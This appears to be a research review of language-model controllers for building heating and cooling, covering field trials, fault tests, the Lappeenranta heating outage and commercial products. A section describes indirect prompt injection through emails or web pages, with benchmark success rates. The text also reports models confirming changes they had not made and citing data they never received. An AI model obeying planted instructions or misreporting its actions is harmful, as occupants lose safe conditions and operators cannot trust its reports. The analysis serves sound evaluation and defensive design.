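The published statistics imply that the trial covered about 29 days. The text-only version ran on 13 of them and the map version on about 11, so both percentage savings depend on only about five days of baseline data.

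The researchers used a regression to separate the controller's effect from the effects of outdoor temperature and occupancy. Its coefficients imply that baseline days were about 1.5 °C milder than the others. Milder weather should have reduced the baseline's heating, so it can't explain GPT-4's advantage. Adjusting for temperature and occupancy raises the estimated saving of the text-only version from 39.5 to 49.5 kWh a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.4 to 57.6.

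This adjustment assumes that each degree of change in outdoor temperature changes electricity use by 6.35 kWh a day under every controller. That assumption conflicts with the researchers' report that the baseline's use stayed fairly constant except in severe cold, whereas GPT-4's followed the weather. If the baseline hardly responded to the weather, its milder days gave it little advantage, and the unadjusted 39.5 kWh is the better estimate.

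The order of the days matters because a building stores heat. When GPT-4 takes over from a controller that held 23 °C, the floor and furniture are still warm and heat the room without using electricity. As a rough guide, suppose the office stores 50 Wh per square metre for each degree, and a unit of electricity delivers three units of heat. Letting the room drift down by 2.6 °C then releases about 42 kWh of heat, which would otherwise take 14 kWh of electricity. Over five consecutive days, this adds less than 3 kWh a day to the apparent saving. If the controllers alternated daily, the stored heat could account for a third of the apparent saving, and the baseline controller would use extra electricity to warm the building up again.

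Sawada and colleagues name the controller for only a few dates, but these show that they changed controllers within a week. The baseline ran on Monday 4 March, the text-only version on Thursday 7 March and the map version on Friday 8 March. Mondays are hard for any heating system if the office has cooled over the weekend. GPT-4 also ran on other Mondays, such as 5 February, when the map version was in use and it was 1 °C outside. The researchers planned the trial three weeks ahead, did not choose dates by the weather, and ran each step twice. They do not say they assigned controllers to days at random, which would have been the simplest protection against all these effects.

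The electricity figures are also uncertain. They come from the building owner's monthly bills to tenants, and the paper does not explain how the researchers derived daily and hourly figures from them.

A trial of this size can detect a 48% saving but not a small one. The regression's standard error for the text-only version is 3.9 kWh a day. GPT-5 saved about 7% in the Tokyo emulator. A 7% saving in this office would be 5.8 kWh a day, about 1.5 standard errors. Detecting a saving that small with 80% probability would take roughly 26 working days under each controller, more than ten weeks in total, even if consecutive days were independent. Field trials against a well-tuned baseline will need to be much longer than this one because the remaining savings are smaller.

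### When nobody votes

The text-only version of GPT-4 could switch off the heating in an area where people were sitting, because a lack of votes was its only information about that area. The version with the map kept heating occupied areas. On 5 February, for example, it held area 7 at 20 °C all day, although the researchers did not consistently receive votes from there. They suggest that the two versions behaved differently because they had different information. The map version used 10.7 kWh a day more than the text-only version.

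Some of the text-only version's extra saving may therefore have come from people being left cold without saying so. The discomfort score can't show whether this happened, because it includes only areas that sent votes, and GPT-4 could turn off a unit when its area sent none.

The system responded well to complaints but depended on people making them. Votes were scarce early in the morning, when the office was likely to be at its coldest, because people started work at different times. Some areas also sent more votes than others. Even with the map, the unit in area 6 stayed off at 17 °C on 5 February until somebody voted −1. GPT-4 then raised the setpoint to 19 °C and switched the unit on, and later switched it off after votes of −0.5 and 0.

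The voters included colleagues of the lead researcher, who works in Mitsubishi Electric's DX Innovation Center. The acknowledgements thank all members of that department for taking part. Colleagues who know that a new system is on trial may vote more favourably, or may put on a jumper instead of reporting that they are cold. The researchers do not mention hiding from occupants which controller was running, which would have been difficult because the setpoints were visible on the thermostats.

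### What people could change or refuse

The software is designed to tell occupants the new setpoints, which they can apply at their thermostats. During the trial, people in the office could influence the heating through their votes. Operators checked that each setpoint was safe before it took effect and could stop any of them.

The paper does not report how often operators corrected GPT-4's setpoints. If they corrected some poor ones, the 47.9% saving and the comfort scores are partly due to them. If they never had to, that would be useful evidence of GPT-4's reliability. The trial was not closed-loop control in the strict sense, because a person stood between the model and the equipment at every step. It tested whether GPT-4's proposals were good enough for people to use over several weeks, but not what happens when a proposal goes straight to the heating without human review.

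Sawada and colleagues think it is feasible to automate a whole building, with the model's output in a format that the central control system can read. For older systems without a software interface, they expect people to operate them by hand or small devices to press the switches.

### Rerunning the prompts without the office

The 2025 paper also contains results from newer models, but these results come from a later analysis of the recorded data, and none of the newer models controlled the office.

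The researchers gave the prompts from 7 March to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two models mostly agreed with GPT-4 in the afternoon but differed in the morning, when the temperature was changing fastest. For one area at 10:00, GPT-4 chose 22 °C, Gemini 23 °C and GPT-4o 24 °C. They also disagreed at 14:00, though, when GPT-4 switched off three of the seven units and the other two models kept them all on. These differences are large compared with the 2.6 °C between GPT-4 and the baseline.

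The researchers also tested whether one query could replace ten. They added a sentence asking the model to justify each temperature using the sensor data and votes, then compared this single answer with the average of ten answers the same model gave without that sentence. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two were within 0.5 °C of each other 92% of the time, compared with 63% for OpenAI's o1. These percentages measure consistency, although the paper calls them accuracy, so a model that chose 18 °C every time would score 100%.

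Projected savings for the newer models need similar care. The researchers divided the regression's 49.5 kWh equally among the seven units, about 7 kWh each. Whenever a newer model would have switched off a unit that GPT-4 had left on, they subtracted that amount from the day's consumption, and in the opposite case they added it. By this method, o1 would have saved 50.6% against the baseline and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.0%. The method ignores comfort, so a model that switched everything off would show the largest saving. It also uses room temperatures that resulted from GPT-4's commands, whereas a different model's commands would have led to different temperatures by the second decision.

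In the last test, Sawada and colleagues asked GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 to write a formula for the trade-off between comfort and electricity, using the data from 7 March. All three proposed the same setpoints, but GPT-4o's formula gave priority to saving electricity and the other two gave priority to comfort. The researchers regard the formulas as promising because designing the weights in such a formula normally takes a lot of data. But if the same setpoints can come with opposite priorities, an operator who reads one of these formulas as an explanation learns little about what the model would do on a colder day.

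### A heated box with a plant in it

On a small test rig, researchers can repeat an experiment under similar conditions without disturbing anyone. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used GPT-4o to control an acrylic greenhouse of 50 by 50 by 60 cm, with a 100 W heater, fans and a live plant. The model received the target, current and outside temperatures. It returned a heater power from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, an on or off command for the fan, and a short reason.

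The researchers compared three controllers. The prompt-only version answered directly. The database-assisted version could first query records of earlier experiments, including some in which an MPC controller had run the greenhouse. The prediction-assisted version tested candidate settings on a thermal model before choosing. The researchers built several thermal models, including a linear one, a neural network, and a hybrid that corrects a physical equation with a neural network. They trained them on 15 recordings that averaged about three and a half hours.

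All the versions could follow a changing target temperature. The database-assisted version and the one with the neural network had the smallest average errors. The prompt-only version was nearly as accurate when it was also told to use the fan as little as possible. That instruction reduced fan use for every version, but the prediction-assisted ones then made larger errors when the target fell, because the fan is the main way to cool the box. No version was best on both accuracy and economy.

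A better forecast did not guarantee better control. The hybrid model predicted temperatures much more accurately than the linear one, but the controllers that used these models had middling errors, and some of the prediction-assisted versions kept oscillating around the target. This qualifies the case for giving a language model a physics tool, although such a tool did help smaller models in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*. The tool can predict the result of each candidate, but the language model still has to propose good ones.

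One failure is particularly relevant to buildings. Rasheed and colleagues asked the database-assisted version to warm the greenhouse from 28.4 to 31.0 °C. Its database query failed, leaving it without temperature records, but it still set the heater to 0.75 and turned the fan on, citing "historical data". The outside air was at 22.6 °C, so the fan worked against the heater. Both commands were within their permitted ranges, and the reason sounded plausible. The problem was immediately visible in the log of database queries, which supports having ordinary software check that a query returned data before accepting a command based on it.

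The rig's size limits what it can show about rooms. At full speed, the fan could replace all the air in the box in about eight seconds, and the box has no concrete floor to store heat. So mistakes show up much sooner than they would in an office, and the experiment can't test heating ahead of a price rise.

### Several people, one heating system

*Integration of Large Language Models into Control Systems for Shared Appliances* (Montet, Löwenmark and colleagues, 2024) examined what an agent does when people ask for different temperatures in conversation, which neither the greenhouse nor the Yokohama trial tested. The experiment ran entirely in software. A GPT-4 chatbot set the target temperature of a simulated boiler for three invented residents, who preferred 20, 21 and 22 °C.

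The chatbot mediated poorly between users. Across 15 scenarios, it followed whoever had asked last, unless the request was absurd, such as 42 °C. When a user insisted, it set temperatures much too cold for a home without considering the other users. It sometimes confirmed a change that it had not made. It handled unclear or chaotic messages better, asking for clarification, and it told users when it could not reach the heating system.

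Montet and colleagues blame the early version of LangChain, the software they used to build the agent, and expected a newer one to improve matters drastically. Their prompts also included only the last two messages, so the chatbot could easily lose track of what the others wanted. Current models and software would probably remember more, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Even with better memory, somebody would have to write a rule for whose preference wins in a shared room. The researchers raise this problem themselves, asking whether it is worse to sweat or to freeze and whether it is easier to put on a jacket than to dress more lightly. In Yokohama, the separate votes for seven areas avoided part of the conflict.

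### Lighting

There is little evidence on lighting. The Yokohama trial measured light levels as an input, but GPT-4 controlled only the heating and cooling units. The greenhouse had LED lamps for the plant, but GPT-4o set only the heater and fan. The most direct evidence comes from the household agent that He and Jazizadeh built with GPT-4o, but its commands changed lamp entries in a data file, not physical lamps.

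The study used real energy records, covering one month for each of two houses in Texas and two in New York. For each house, the researchers gave the agent 120 requests, of which 25 concerned device status and control. These 25 were split evenly among five types. Two types were requests for information, such as whether the living-room light was on. The other three required a command, such as turning off all the kitchen appliances or setting the living-room light to a brightness good for reading.

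The researchers gave each reply 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if part of the reasoning was valid but the result was not fully right, and 0 if it was wrong. The 86% reported for device control is the average of these scores, not the share of commands that worked. It also combines results for questions and commands, and for lamps and air conditioners. Rules that link devices, such as keeping the kitchen light on while the dishwasher runs, were in a separate scheduling and automation category, where the score was 74%.

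Some of these requests have no single right answer. A good brightness for reading, for example, depends on the lamp, the daylight and the reader's eyes. Checking the agent's choice against a data file can show only that the number is plausible. A test in a real room would need a light sensor on the desk and a person to say whether the light was comfortable.

Device requests took 19 seconds on average, which is fine for a thermostat but far too long for someone waiting for a light in a dark corridor. The average request across all categories cost 7.8 cents, which would buy about 0.39 kWh of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, enough to run a 10 W lamp for 39 hours. Device requests probably cost less than that average, but an agent that handled each lamp individually would still be unlikely to save more than it spent.

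A supervisory agent that made one set of decisions a day for a whole floor would avoid both problems. Testing it would require meters on the lighting circuits, light sensors on the desks, and a count of how often people turned the lights back on.

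## Wrong inputs, outages and attacks: fault tests and incident reports

When a database query failed during the greenhouse experiment, GPT-4o set the heater anyway and cited records it had not received. Data faults are also common in working buildings, where sensors drift, gateways stop updating, installers mix up labels, and price files arrive with an hour missing. Feedback corrects a controller's mistakes only while the readings match the real room, so faulty readings lead to the wrong heating.

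### A sensor that reads 2 °C high

Suppose the thermostat in a heated room always shows 2 °C more than the true temperature, and the setpoint is 21 °C. The PI loop changes the heating until the error is zero. That happens when the display shows 21 °C and the room is at 19 °C. In general,

room temperature = setpoint − sensor error

Better tuning doesn't help, because it only brings the reading to the target sooner. The trend graph on the operator's screen looks perfect, and in winter the fault looks like a saving, because a room at 19 °C loses about 10% less heat than one at 21 °C when it is 0 °C outside. In summer, cooling the example room until the same sensor shows 26 °C takes the air down to 24 °C, which needs about 11% more electricity when it is 35 °C outside.

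Sensor faults are common. Sensor bias and long-term drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in VAV terminal units, the boxes that regulate the air for each zone, according to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021).

A language model that chooses setpoints receives the same wrong reading, but it may have other information to compare it with. For example, if a room seems to need much less heat than an identical neighbour, its reading may be wrong. Occupants' votes can also help. In Yokohama, a vote of −1 in an area that appeared to be at 21 °C would probably have led GPT-4 to raise the setpoint, warming the room even if nobody found the fault. The room stays cold if nobody in the area votes.

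### Frozen readings and swapped rooms

A frozen sensor repeats its last value, so its effect depends on whether that value is below or above the setpoint. If it froze at 20.5 °C with a setpoint of 21 °C, the error stays at 0.5 °C and the integral term in the PI loop grows until the heater runs at full power. With a 6 kW heater, 5 °C outside and no other heat, the example room (R = 5 K/kW, C = 4 kWh/K) passes 25 °C in just under seven hours and keeps warming towards 35 °C. If the sensor froze at 21.5 °C, the loop shuts the heating off and the room falls to about 16 °C in eight hours.

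A language model could mistake a frozen sensor reading for a stable room temperature. The prompt in the Tokyo simulation included each temperature's change over the last minute, which would be zero for a frozen sensor, just as for a stable room. ThermoLLM's ten-row history would contain better evidence of a fault, because it would show the same value ten times while the heating ran at full power. Even that isn't conclusive, since a thermostat that rounds to half a degree can show one value for hours.

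Swapped labels cause a stranger failure. Suppose each of two rooms has its own heating loop, but each loop receives the other room's temperature. Let a and b be the rooms' temperatures above target, and K the heating that a loop removes per degree:

C da/dt = −a/R − K b

C db/dt = −b/R − K a

Adding the equations shows that a + b shrinks, as it should. Subtracting them shows that a − b grows whenever K is larger than 1/R, and always grows with an integral term. The rooms therefore drift apart until one heater is fully on and the other is off, while their average stays on target. A floor average on the operator's screen would hide the problem. The individual readings would show one warm room with its valve shut and one cold room with its valve open, which looks like two broken valves.

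Automatic labelling at 95% accuracy, in the middle of the range Neubauer and colleagues report, would leave 100 wrong labels in a building with 2,000 points, though only some of those labels would be used in control decisions.

### Prices in the wrong unit or the wrong hour

Wholesale markets usually quote electricity per megawatt-hour and retail tariffs per kilowatt-hour, so a mix-up changes the price by a factor of 1,000. If the software makes the same mistake for every hour, the timing of pre-cooling doesn't change, because the rule only compares prices with each other. But if the price is 1,000 times too high, a controller that weighs cost against comfort might stop cooling altogether. SMUD gives its energy price in cents and its demand charge in dollars, so an agent that received the two numbers without units could treat the demand charge as 100 times too small and ignore the building's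 peak.

Time errors make the controller act at the wrong hours. Sacramento is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in summer, so a price file in UTC lists the 16:00 to 21:00 peak as 23:00 to 04:00. If software dropped the time-zone marker, the agent would pre-cool an empty office in the evening and treat the real peak as low-price hours.

A one-hour error is harder to spot. If the controller's clock misses the change to summer time, it expects the peak an hour late. In the earlier four-hour example, the last and heaviest hour of pre-cooling then falls inside the real peak, and the day's energy saving drops from 33 cents per room to about 9. The room also draws up to 2.15 kW in the peak period, compared with 0.95 kW for a room that is never pre-cooled. If the building's total demand follows its cooling, one afternoon with this error adds $12 per room to that month's demand charge,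 more than the roughly $7 in energy that a whole month of correct pre-cooling saves.

A missing hour can do the same thing. The day the clocks go forward has 23 hours, and software that puts the prices into 24 slots in order shifts every price after the gap. Other software fills the gap with a zero, which is always lower than the next price, so the pre-cooling rule would call for maximum cooling in that hour, even in the middle of the peak.

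A language model might well catch a free hour or a midnight price peak, because both are odd for a tariff. It is much less likely to catch a one-hour shift, because the shifted price list looks ordinary.

### An RL controller with random readings

No one seems to have published a test that feeds such faults to a language model running a building's HVAC. In the closest test, Song and colleagues added noise to the outdoor temperature, which hardly affected GPT-4. Xu and colleagues ran a harder test, giving an RL controller wrong indoor temperatures.

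The researchers simulated a one-zone building and a four-zone building in EnergyPlus, with August weather in Riverside, California. The controller chose air flows every 15 minutes to hold the rooms between 19 and 24 °C at the lowest energy cost. At every simulated minute, each sensor had a fixed probability of returning a random number between 10 and 40 °C instead of the true temperature. The researchers also tested a fault-tolerant version, in which one neural network predicts the temperature from earlier readings and commands, and another chooses between the prediction and the sensor reading. The table gives the results for the four-zone building, with discomfort shown as a range across zones.

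| Chance of a false reading | Standard controller: time out of range | Cost | Fault-tolerant version: time out of range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–1.4% | 258 | 0.1–1.6% | 259 |
| 10% | 1.7–9.3% | 246 | 0–1.5% | 259 |
| 40% | 14.6–30.6% | 221 | 0.1–2.6% | 302 |
| 80% | 36.4–59.6% | 188 | 0–4.1% | 321 |

When most of its readings were false, the standard controller left the rooms out of range between a third and three fifths of the time. Its energy cost fell by 27%, which would look like an improvement to an owner who saw only the bills. The fault-tolerant version kept the rooms comfortable, but its energy cost was 24% higher than without faults.

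Runs of false readings put the zones out of range more of the time than scattered ones did. When each fault lasted five minutes and a new one began with a probability of 10% a minute, roughly two fifths of the readings were false, and the four zones were out of range 18 to 43% of the time. With scattered faults at a similar rate, they were out of range 14.6 to 30.6% of the time (see the table).

These faults are easier to detect than most real ones. A reading that jumps from 21 to 38 °C in a minute is obviously wrong, but a constant 2 °C error is harder to notice. The fault-tolerant version also learns what is normal from a building's first few days, when the researchers assume the sensors are sound. If a sensor were wrong from installation, the system would judge later readings partly against faulty data.

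The RL controller received only the current temperatures, the time, sunshine and a weather forecast. A language model given a table of recent readings might cope better, because it could identify a 17 °C rise in one minute as implausible for an office. This would be easy to test in an emulator like the one for the Tokyo office.

It would also need a comparison. *Alpha* (2026), which describes a system for injecting faults into simulated robots controlled by language models, points out that a failure may come from the language model or may be one that any competent controller would also suffer. An ordinary thermostat would also fail with the 2 °C bias, so a test of a building agent should run fixed rules through the same faults and report the difference in results.

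### Can a language model tell that a reading is wrong?

Ordinary software can catch many data faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests agents with seven kinds of detectable fault, including timeouts, malformed replies and stale data. It separately treats the case where a tool returns a wrong but plausible value that raises no error. A biased sensor reading and a price list shifted by an hour are both faults of this kind, and a program that checks only the format will pass them on to the model.

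Fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise equipment faults. Neubauer and colleagues report that Zhang and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a standard collection of air-handler faults, raising its accuracy from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The improvement carried over to data from other air handlers, but VAV boxes and chillers needed separate training.

Without such training the results are weaker. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 4,400 samples of normal and abnormal conditions in a smart home. Each sample was either a snapshot of 62 devices or a sequence of events, and the model had to name the faulty devices or answer that all was normal. Some snapshots had the heater and the air conditioner on together. In one kind of sequence, a humidifier ran while the humidity kept falling, a fault similar to a stuck heating valve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected anomalies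 with an accuracy of 66.1% in snapshots and 57.8% in sequences. Models that noticed a problem often gave the wrong cause.

The researchers made the anomalies by editing normal records, some of which GPT-5 had written. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 may well score higher. The test was easier than running a building in one respect, because the researchers told the model to look for faults, whereas a model controlling a building is told to issue commands and has to notice faults by itself.

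In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026) tested how four open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters respond when a person contradicts a sensor. In 48 smart-home conflicts, each model received a log from motion, door and appliance sensors and a false statement by the user. The models followed the user in 62.5 to 91.7% of cases, depending on the model. When the sensor data were raw motion readings from a wearable device, the models almost never followed the sensor.

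The format of the data seems to matter. When health readings came with a label and a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65, the models followed the user in at most 15% of cases. They still weren't reliably right, since only 5 to 55% of their answers matched the sensor and the rest matched neither source. The health questions also cover a different subject from the smart-home ones, so the format may not explain the whole gap. All four models had to answer immediately by picking a letter, and a larger model that reasons first might do much better.

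Deferring to people would help a heating agent in the room with the biased sensor, where the person who feels cold is right and the thermostat is wrong, but it would hurt if somebody said the windows were shut while a contact sensor showed one open. A designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of statement, whether the person or the sensor takes priority. A prompt that omits this leaves the choice to the model.

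Agents may also notice evidence that they are wrong and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through records of agents' runs on general tasks. In 68 runs, 72% of the total, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually planned again or retried, and no response fully removed the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error. A similar failure in a building would be an agent that keeps trying new ways to heat a room without recognising that the valve is stuck.

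Most of the controllers described so far start each decision from a fresh request, which limits this problem. The Tokyo loop sent GPT-5 only the readings and previous commands, so the model's beliefs, mistaken or correct, could not pass from one reply to the next. If it correctly suspected a faulty sensor, it would have to discover the fault again every five minutes.

Some designs use separate software, rather than the language model, to detect faults. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, simulated this arrangement on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. Once a fault was detected, language-model agents proposed a recovery, which fixed checks had to approve. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, could find valid recoveries in the time available, though they had the advantage of knowing that something was wrong.

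### Late replies and lost connections

Simulations often leave out the time a model takes to reply. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), agents regulated the temperature of two heaters in a simulation that paused for 30 seconds at each decision to give the model time to respond. The Tokyo emulator similarly waited for GPT-5.

When a reply never arrives, the equipment usually keeps its last command. Suppose the connection fails as the price peak begins, while the example room and its setpoint are still at 22 °C from pre-cooling. The local loop then holds 22 °C through the most expensive hours, and the electricity for the eight hours costs $2.07, compared with $1.35 for a room that was never pre-cooled. An agent that commands dampers directly could leave a room in a worse state. If it had cut the outdoor air to 200 m³/h while the room was half empty and ten people then came back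 from lunch, the carbon dioxide would rise toward 1,320 ppm. An expiry time on every command would prevent both problems, provided that a sensible fallback takes over.

Small failure rates add up over a day. If an agent reads four data sources every 15 minutes and each read has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one read will fail on 98% of days. At that rate, an agent that handles missing data badly will do so almost daily.

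Long outages happen without any attacker. *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the annual review by the Finnish communications regulator Viestintävirasto, describes in its foreword two very extensive and long disruptions of mobile networks in early 2016. They hit hardest the organisations whose life-critical services depended on those networks. A building that reaches its language model over one mobile connection has the same weakness, though its local control loops would keep working.

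### Lappeenranta, 2016

In autumn 2016, a denial-of-service attack cut off the heating in two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, in south-eastern Finland. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reported that the flood of traffic made the computers controlling the heating restart repeatedly, so the heating never worked. The building manager, Valtia, first noticed strange alarms and could not reach the system remotely, according to OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016). Ventilation and hot water also failed.

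Accounts differ on how long it lasted. Metropolitan.fi, citing an interview with Valtia's chief executive, gives late October to 3 November. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives 3 to 4 November. The difference matters because a heavy building with a time constant of 100 hours and no other heat would cool from 21 °C to about 15 °C after one day at −5 °C outside, to 11 °C after two days, and to near freezing after a week.

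Viestintävirasto, Finland's communications regulator, concluded that the attackers used the heating controllers to attack a target outside Finland, and that the devices could not handle the traffic. News reports described an attack on the buildings' own systems, but the regulator's account is probably better, since it comes from the national authority after the event. By that account, the residents lost their heating even though nobody was trying to turn it off.

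Valtia repaired the systems by switching them to manual and moving them behind firewalls, according to Nextgov. Finding the cause was harder than the repair, because the maintenance staff had little or no training in network attacks.

The controllers in Lappeenranta ran ordinary programs, with no language model, so the incident is not evidence that agents make buildings less secure. An agent that calls a hosted model needs only an outgoing connection, so nobody has to expose the building's controller to the internet. But the incident shows that local control can fail along with the systems above it. An agent in a data centre would have lost access just as Valtia's administrators did, and fixed rules stored on the restarting controller would not have run either.

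Exposed controllers were not rare. Viestintävirasto also lists a May 2016 news report that criminals had broken into the unprotected remote-management systems of Finnish ice rinks' cooling plants and used them to send text messages to premium-rate services. Metropolitan.fi's *Over 2,000 unprotected building automation systems found in Finland* reports that Viestintävirasto's survey two years later found about as many unprotected automation systems as in earlier years. Building automation was the largest group, and only about 20 were industrial systems.

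### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker who can't reach the controller may still be able to plant instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A language model receives its owner's instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may follow the planted instructions. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that ran 1,054 test cases on 30 agents with access to tools. Roughly one in four attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker worded the planted instruction more forcefully. Developers have trained models to give trusted instructions more weight, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Processing outside text separately from the agent's instructions is effective, but it makes it harder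 for the agent to combine information from several sources. The survey concludes that the weakness is architectural and that a better system prompt won't remove it. It also warns that the studies differ in their agents and attacks, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so one in four is a poor estimate for any particular building.

An agent's exposure to attack depends on what it reads. The Tokyo prompt consisted of numbers and fixed text, which gives an outsider very little room to manipulate the agent. An agent is easier to attack if it also reads residents' messages, maintenance notes, or room bookings to predict occupancy. But the ability to use these sources also makes a language model attractive here, since they are useful and a numerical controller can't use most of them.

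The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In Yokohama, the instruction could at worst have made the agent propose a setpoint at the edge of the permitted range or propose switching off a unit, and a person would have seen the proposal before it took effect. An agent that controls equipment directly could close the outdoor-air damper to its minimum in a room full of people. A range check would not catch either case.

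### When the provider changes the model

The provider of a hosted model can replace the model it serves under a given name, or change its default amount of reasoning, while the prompt and the building stay the same. Requesting a dated version, as Shioda and colleagues did with GPT-5, prevents this until the provider retires that version.

In the Yokohama records, GPT-4o chose 24 °C in one case where GPT-4 had chosen 22 °C, which suggests how large the effect could be. When it is 8.4 °C outside, the warmer room loses about 15% more heat. Both settings are reasonable for an office, so no range check or alarm would flag the change.

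In that office, an update that wasted 7% could run for more than a month before anyone could separate its effect on the meter readings from the weather's. If the update came in the middle of a savings trial, the trial would average the results of two different controllers.

Speed can also change between model versions. A version that reasoned three times as long as GPT-5 did in the Tokyo test would need up to 282 seconds, which barely fits in a five-minute cycle.

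An unchanged model's outputs also vary from run to run, so one odd setpoint doesn't prove that the model was updated. Neubauer and colleagues call for tests across model versions. An owner could run a simple one by sending a few hundred recorded requests to the old and new versions several times each and comparing the setpoints. Like the rerun of the Yokohama prompts, this test would reveal a tendency to choose 24 °C but not how well the new version controls a room.

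## Commercial deployments and earlier learned controllers in working buildings

Commercial software already adjusts heating and cooling in many thousands of buildings without a person approving each command. Judging by vendors' own descriptions, language models seem to do little of this work. Where a company says it uses one, the model answers questions and carries out requests from staff, while numerical methods calculate the routine setpoints. A buyer can learn more by asking which program calculates a command and who can stop it than from marketing terms like "agentic" and "autonomous".

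### An assistant beside a controller

BrainBox AI, a Montreal company founded in 2017, sells both a language-model assistant and a separate automatic controller. Trane Technologies, a large maker of HVAC equipment, bought the company at the start of 2025. Their network covers more than 68,000 buildings, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site.

BrainBox AI's controller runs around the clock. Calado Varela, the company's control and safety manager, writes in *Lifting the veil on BrainBox AI’s data architecture* that it reads the building's data and calculates new commands every minute for water equipment, such as boilers and chillers, and every five minutes for fans and dampers. A program called Guardian and a set of rules based on ASHRAE standards then check the commands against current conditions in the building.

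Calado Varela mentions no language model in this loop, and one would be poorly suited to it. The two cycles add up to 1,728 decisions a day, which would cost $64 per building at the 3.7 cents per GPT-5 call in the Tokyo simulation. GPT-5's average reply time of 45 seconds would also take up most of a one-minute cycle. Instead, deep-learning models forecast room temperatures up to six hours ahead, according to BrainBox AI's *Advancing AI for reduced building energy consumption*. The company puts their accuracy at 96%. If that means an average error of 4% of the temperature, the error in a 22 °C room is 0.9 °C when calculated in Celsius but 1.6 °C when calculated in Fahrenheit, so a figure in degrees would be more useful.

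BrainBox AI's assistant, ARIA, does use language models. The company says its tasks include diagnosing faults, producing charts and recommendations, and simple jobs such as changing HVAC schedules and setpoints. Customers have to install the automatic controller before they can use ARIA. Caylent, the contractor that built ARIA, used several language models and gave most of the work to Anthropic's Claude because it was accurate at turning questions into database queries, a skill quite different from predicting how a room will respond to a damper.

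So a language model can change a setpoint in a working building today, but at a person's request. The request seems to serve as the approval, since BrainBox AI's description includes no further confirmation step. The model could still misunderstand the request, or confirm a change it has not made, as the chatbot for three invented residents did. Reading the setpoint back from the equipment would catch the second error.

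BrainBox had a commercial reason to be cautious, because its technology chief, Jean-Simon Venne, expected building engineers to abandon the assistant after its first hallucination (a fluent but false answer), according to *BrainBox Figured Out How to Eliminate Hallucinations in Its Gen AI* (2024). In May 2026, according to BetaKit, he was still describing agents that adjust temperatures without human intervention as something he envisioned.

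Trane's marketing blurs the distinction between forecasting and generative AI. Trane sells the automatic controller as Trane Autonomous Control, promising "generative AI" and operation without human interaction. But the functions it lists (monitoring conditions, predicting needs and adjusting equipment) match BrainBox's forecasting controller and don't require a model that generates text.

### Honeywell, Noda, R-Zero and PassiveLogic

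As described, Honeywell's Forge Cognition comes closest to offering agents that control whole buildings. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that its agents check alarms, look for failing equipment and coordinate actions across connected systems. Operators can use simulations to evaluate changes before making them. Customers choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the software at any time.

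Honeywell is piloting it at NVIDIA's Voyager campus, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two of its own campuses. The company's 300,000 installed sites are potential customers, not current users. The October report doesn't identify what kind of model the agents use, how setpoints are calculated or which mode each pilot uses, so the Voyager pilot is not yet evidence that a language model can run a building.

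Noda, a Washington company, makes the strongest claim of autonomy, saying that its platform finds a problem, fixes it and verifies the result without human intervention, according to Russo (2026) in *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*. The company reports a portfolio of 1,200 buildings. Its chief executive, Kate Henningsen, told Russo that the technology was only about 32% accurate a year earlier, but the article gives neither the current figure nor what Noda measured. She also said that staff carry out only 15% of AI-generated work recommendations, which suggests that many fixes still wait for a person. The article does not establish whether a language model sends commands to the equipment.

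R-Zero's software uses occupancy data to adjust ventilation through the existing BMS, so its numerical work is mostly matching airflow to the number of people present. PassiveLogic uses a physical model of the building and its equipment. In its July launch announcement, PassiveLogic (2026) calls the result Level 3 autonomy, on a scale where most current building automation is at Level 0. Neither company's published description mentions a language model or an approval step for individual commands. PassiveLogic's scale is separate from the four levels of responsibility that Neubauer and colleagues use.

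### Savings that the sellers measured

Every savings figure for these products comes from the company that sells the product. The figures appear in company announcements, BrainBox AI's *AI Control*, and two BrainBox case studies. One case study, *Cammeby's achieves 15.8% reduction in HVAC energy use and costs*, covers a New York office tower, and the other, reported by Facilities Dive, covers Loyola University. Trane Technologies announced the figure for its new controller in August 2026.

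| Vendor | Claimed saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BrainBox AI and Trane | Up to 25% of HVAC energy costs and 40% of HVAC carbon emissions | Headline claim |
| BrainBox AI, New York office tower | 15.8% of HVAC energy | Vendor's case study |
| BrainBox AI, Loyola University | 10% of HVAC energy costs | Vendor's case study |
| Trane, new controller not yet on sale | Up to 19% of energy | Early testing |
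| R-Zero | 20–40% of HVAC energy, and 30% at one hospital | Internal study |
| Noda | 0.5–2% growth in net operating income, no energy figure | Self-reported |
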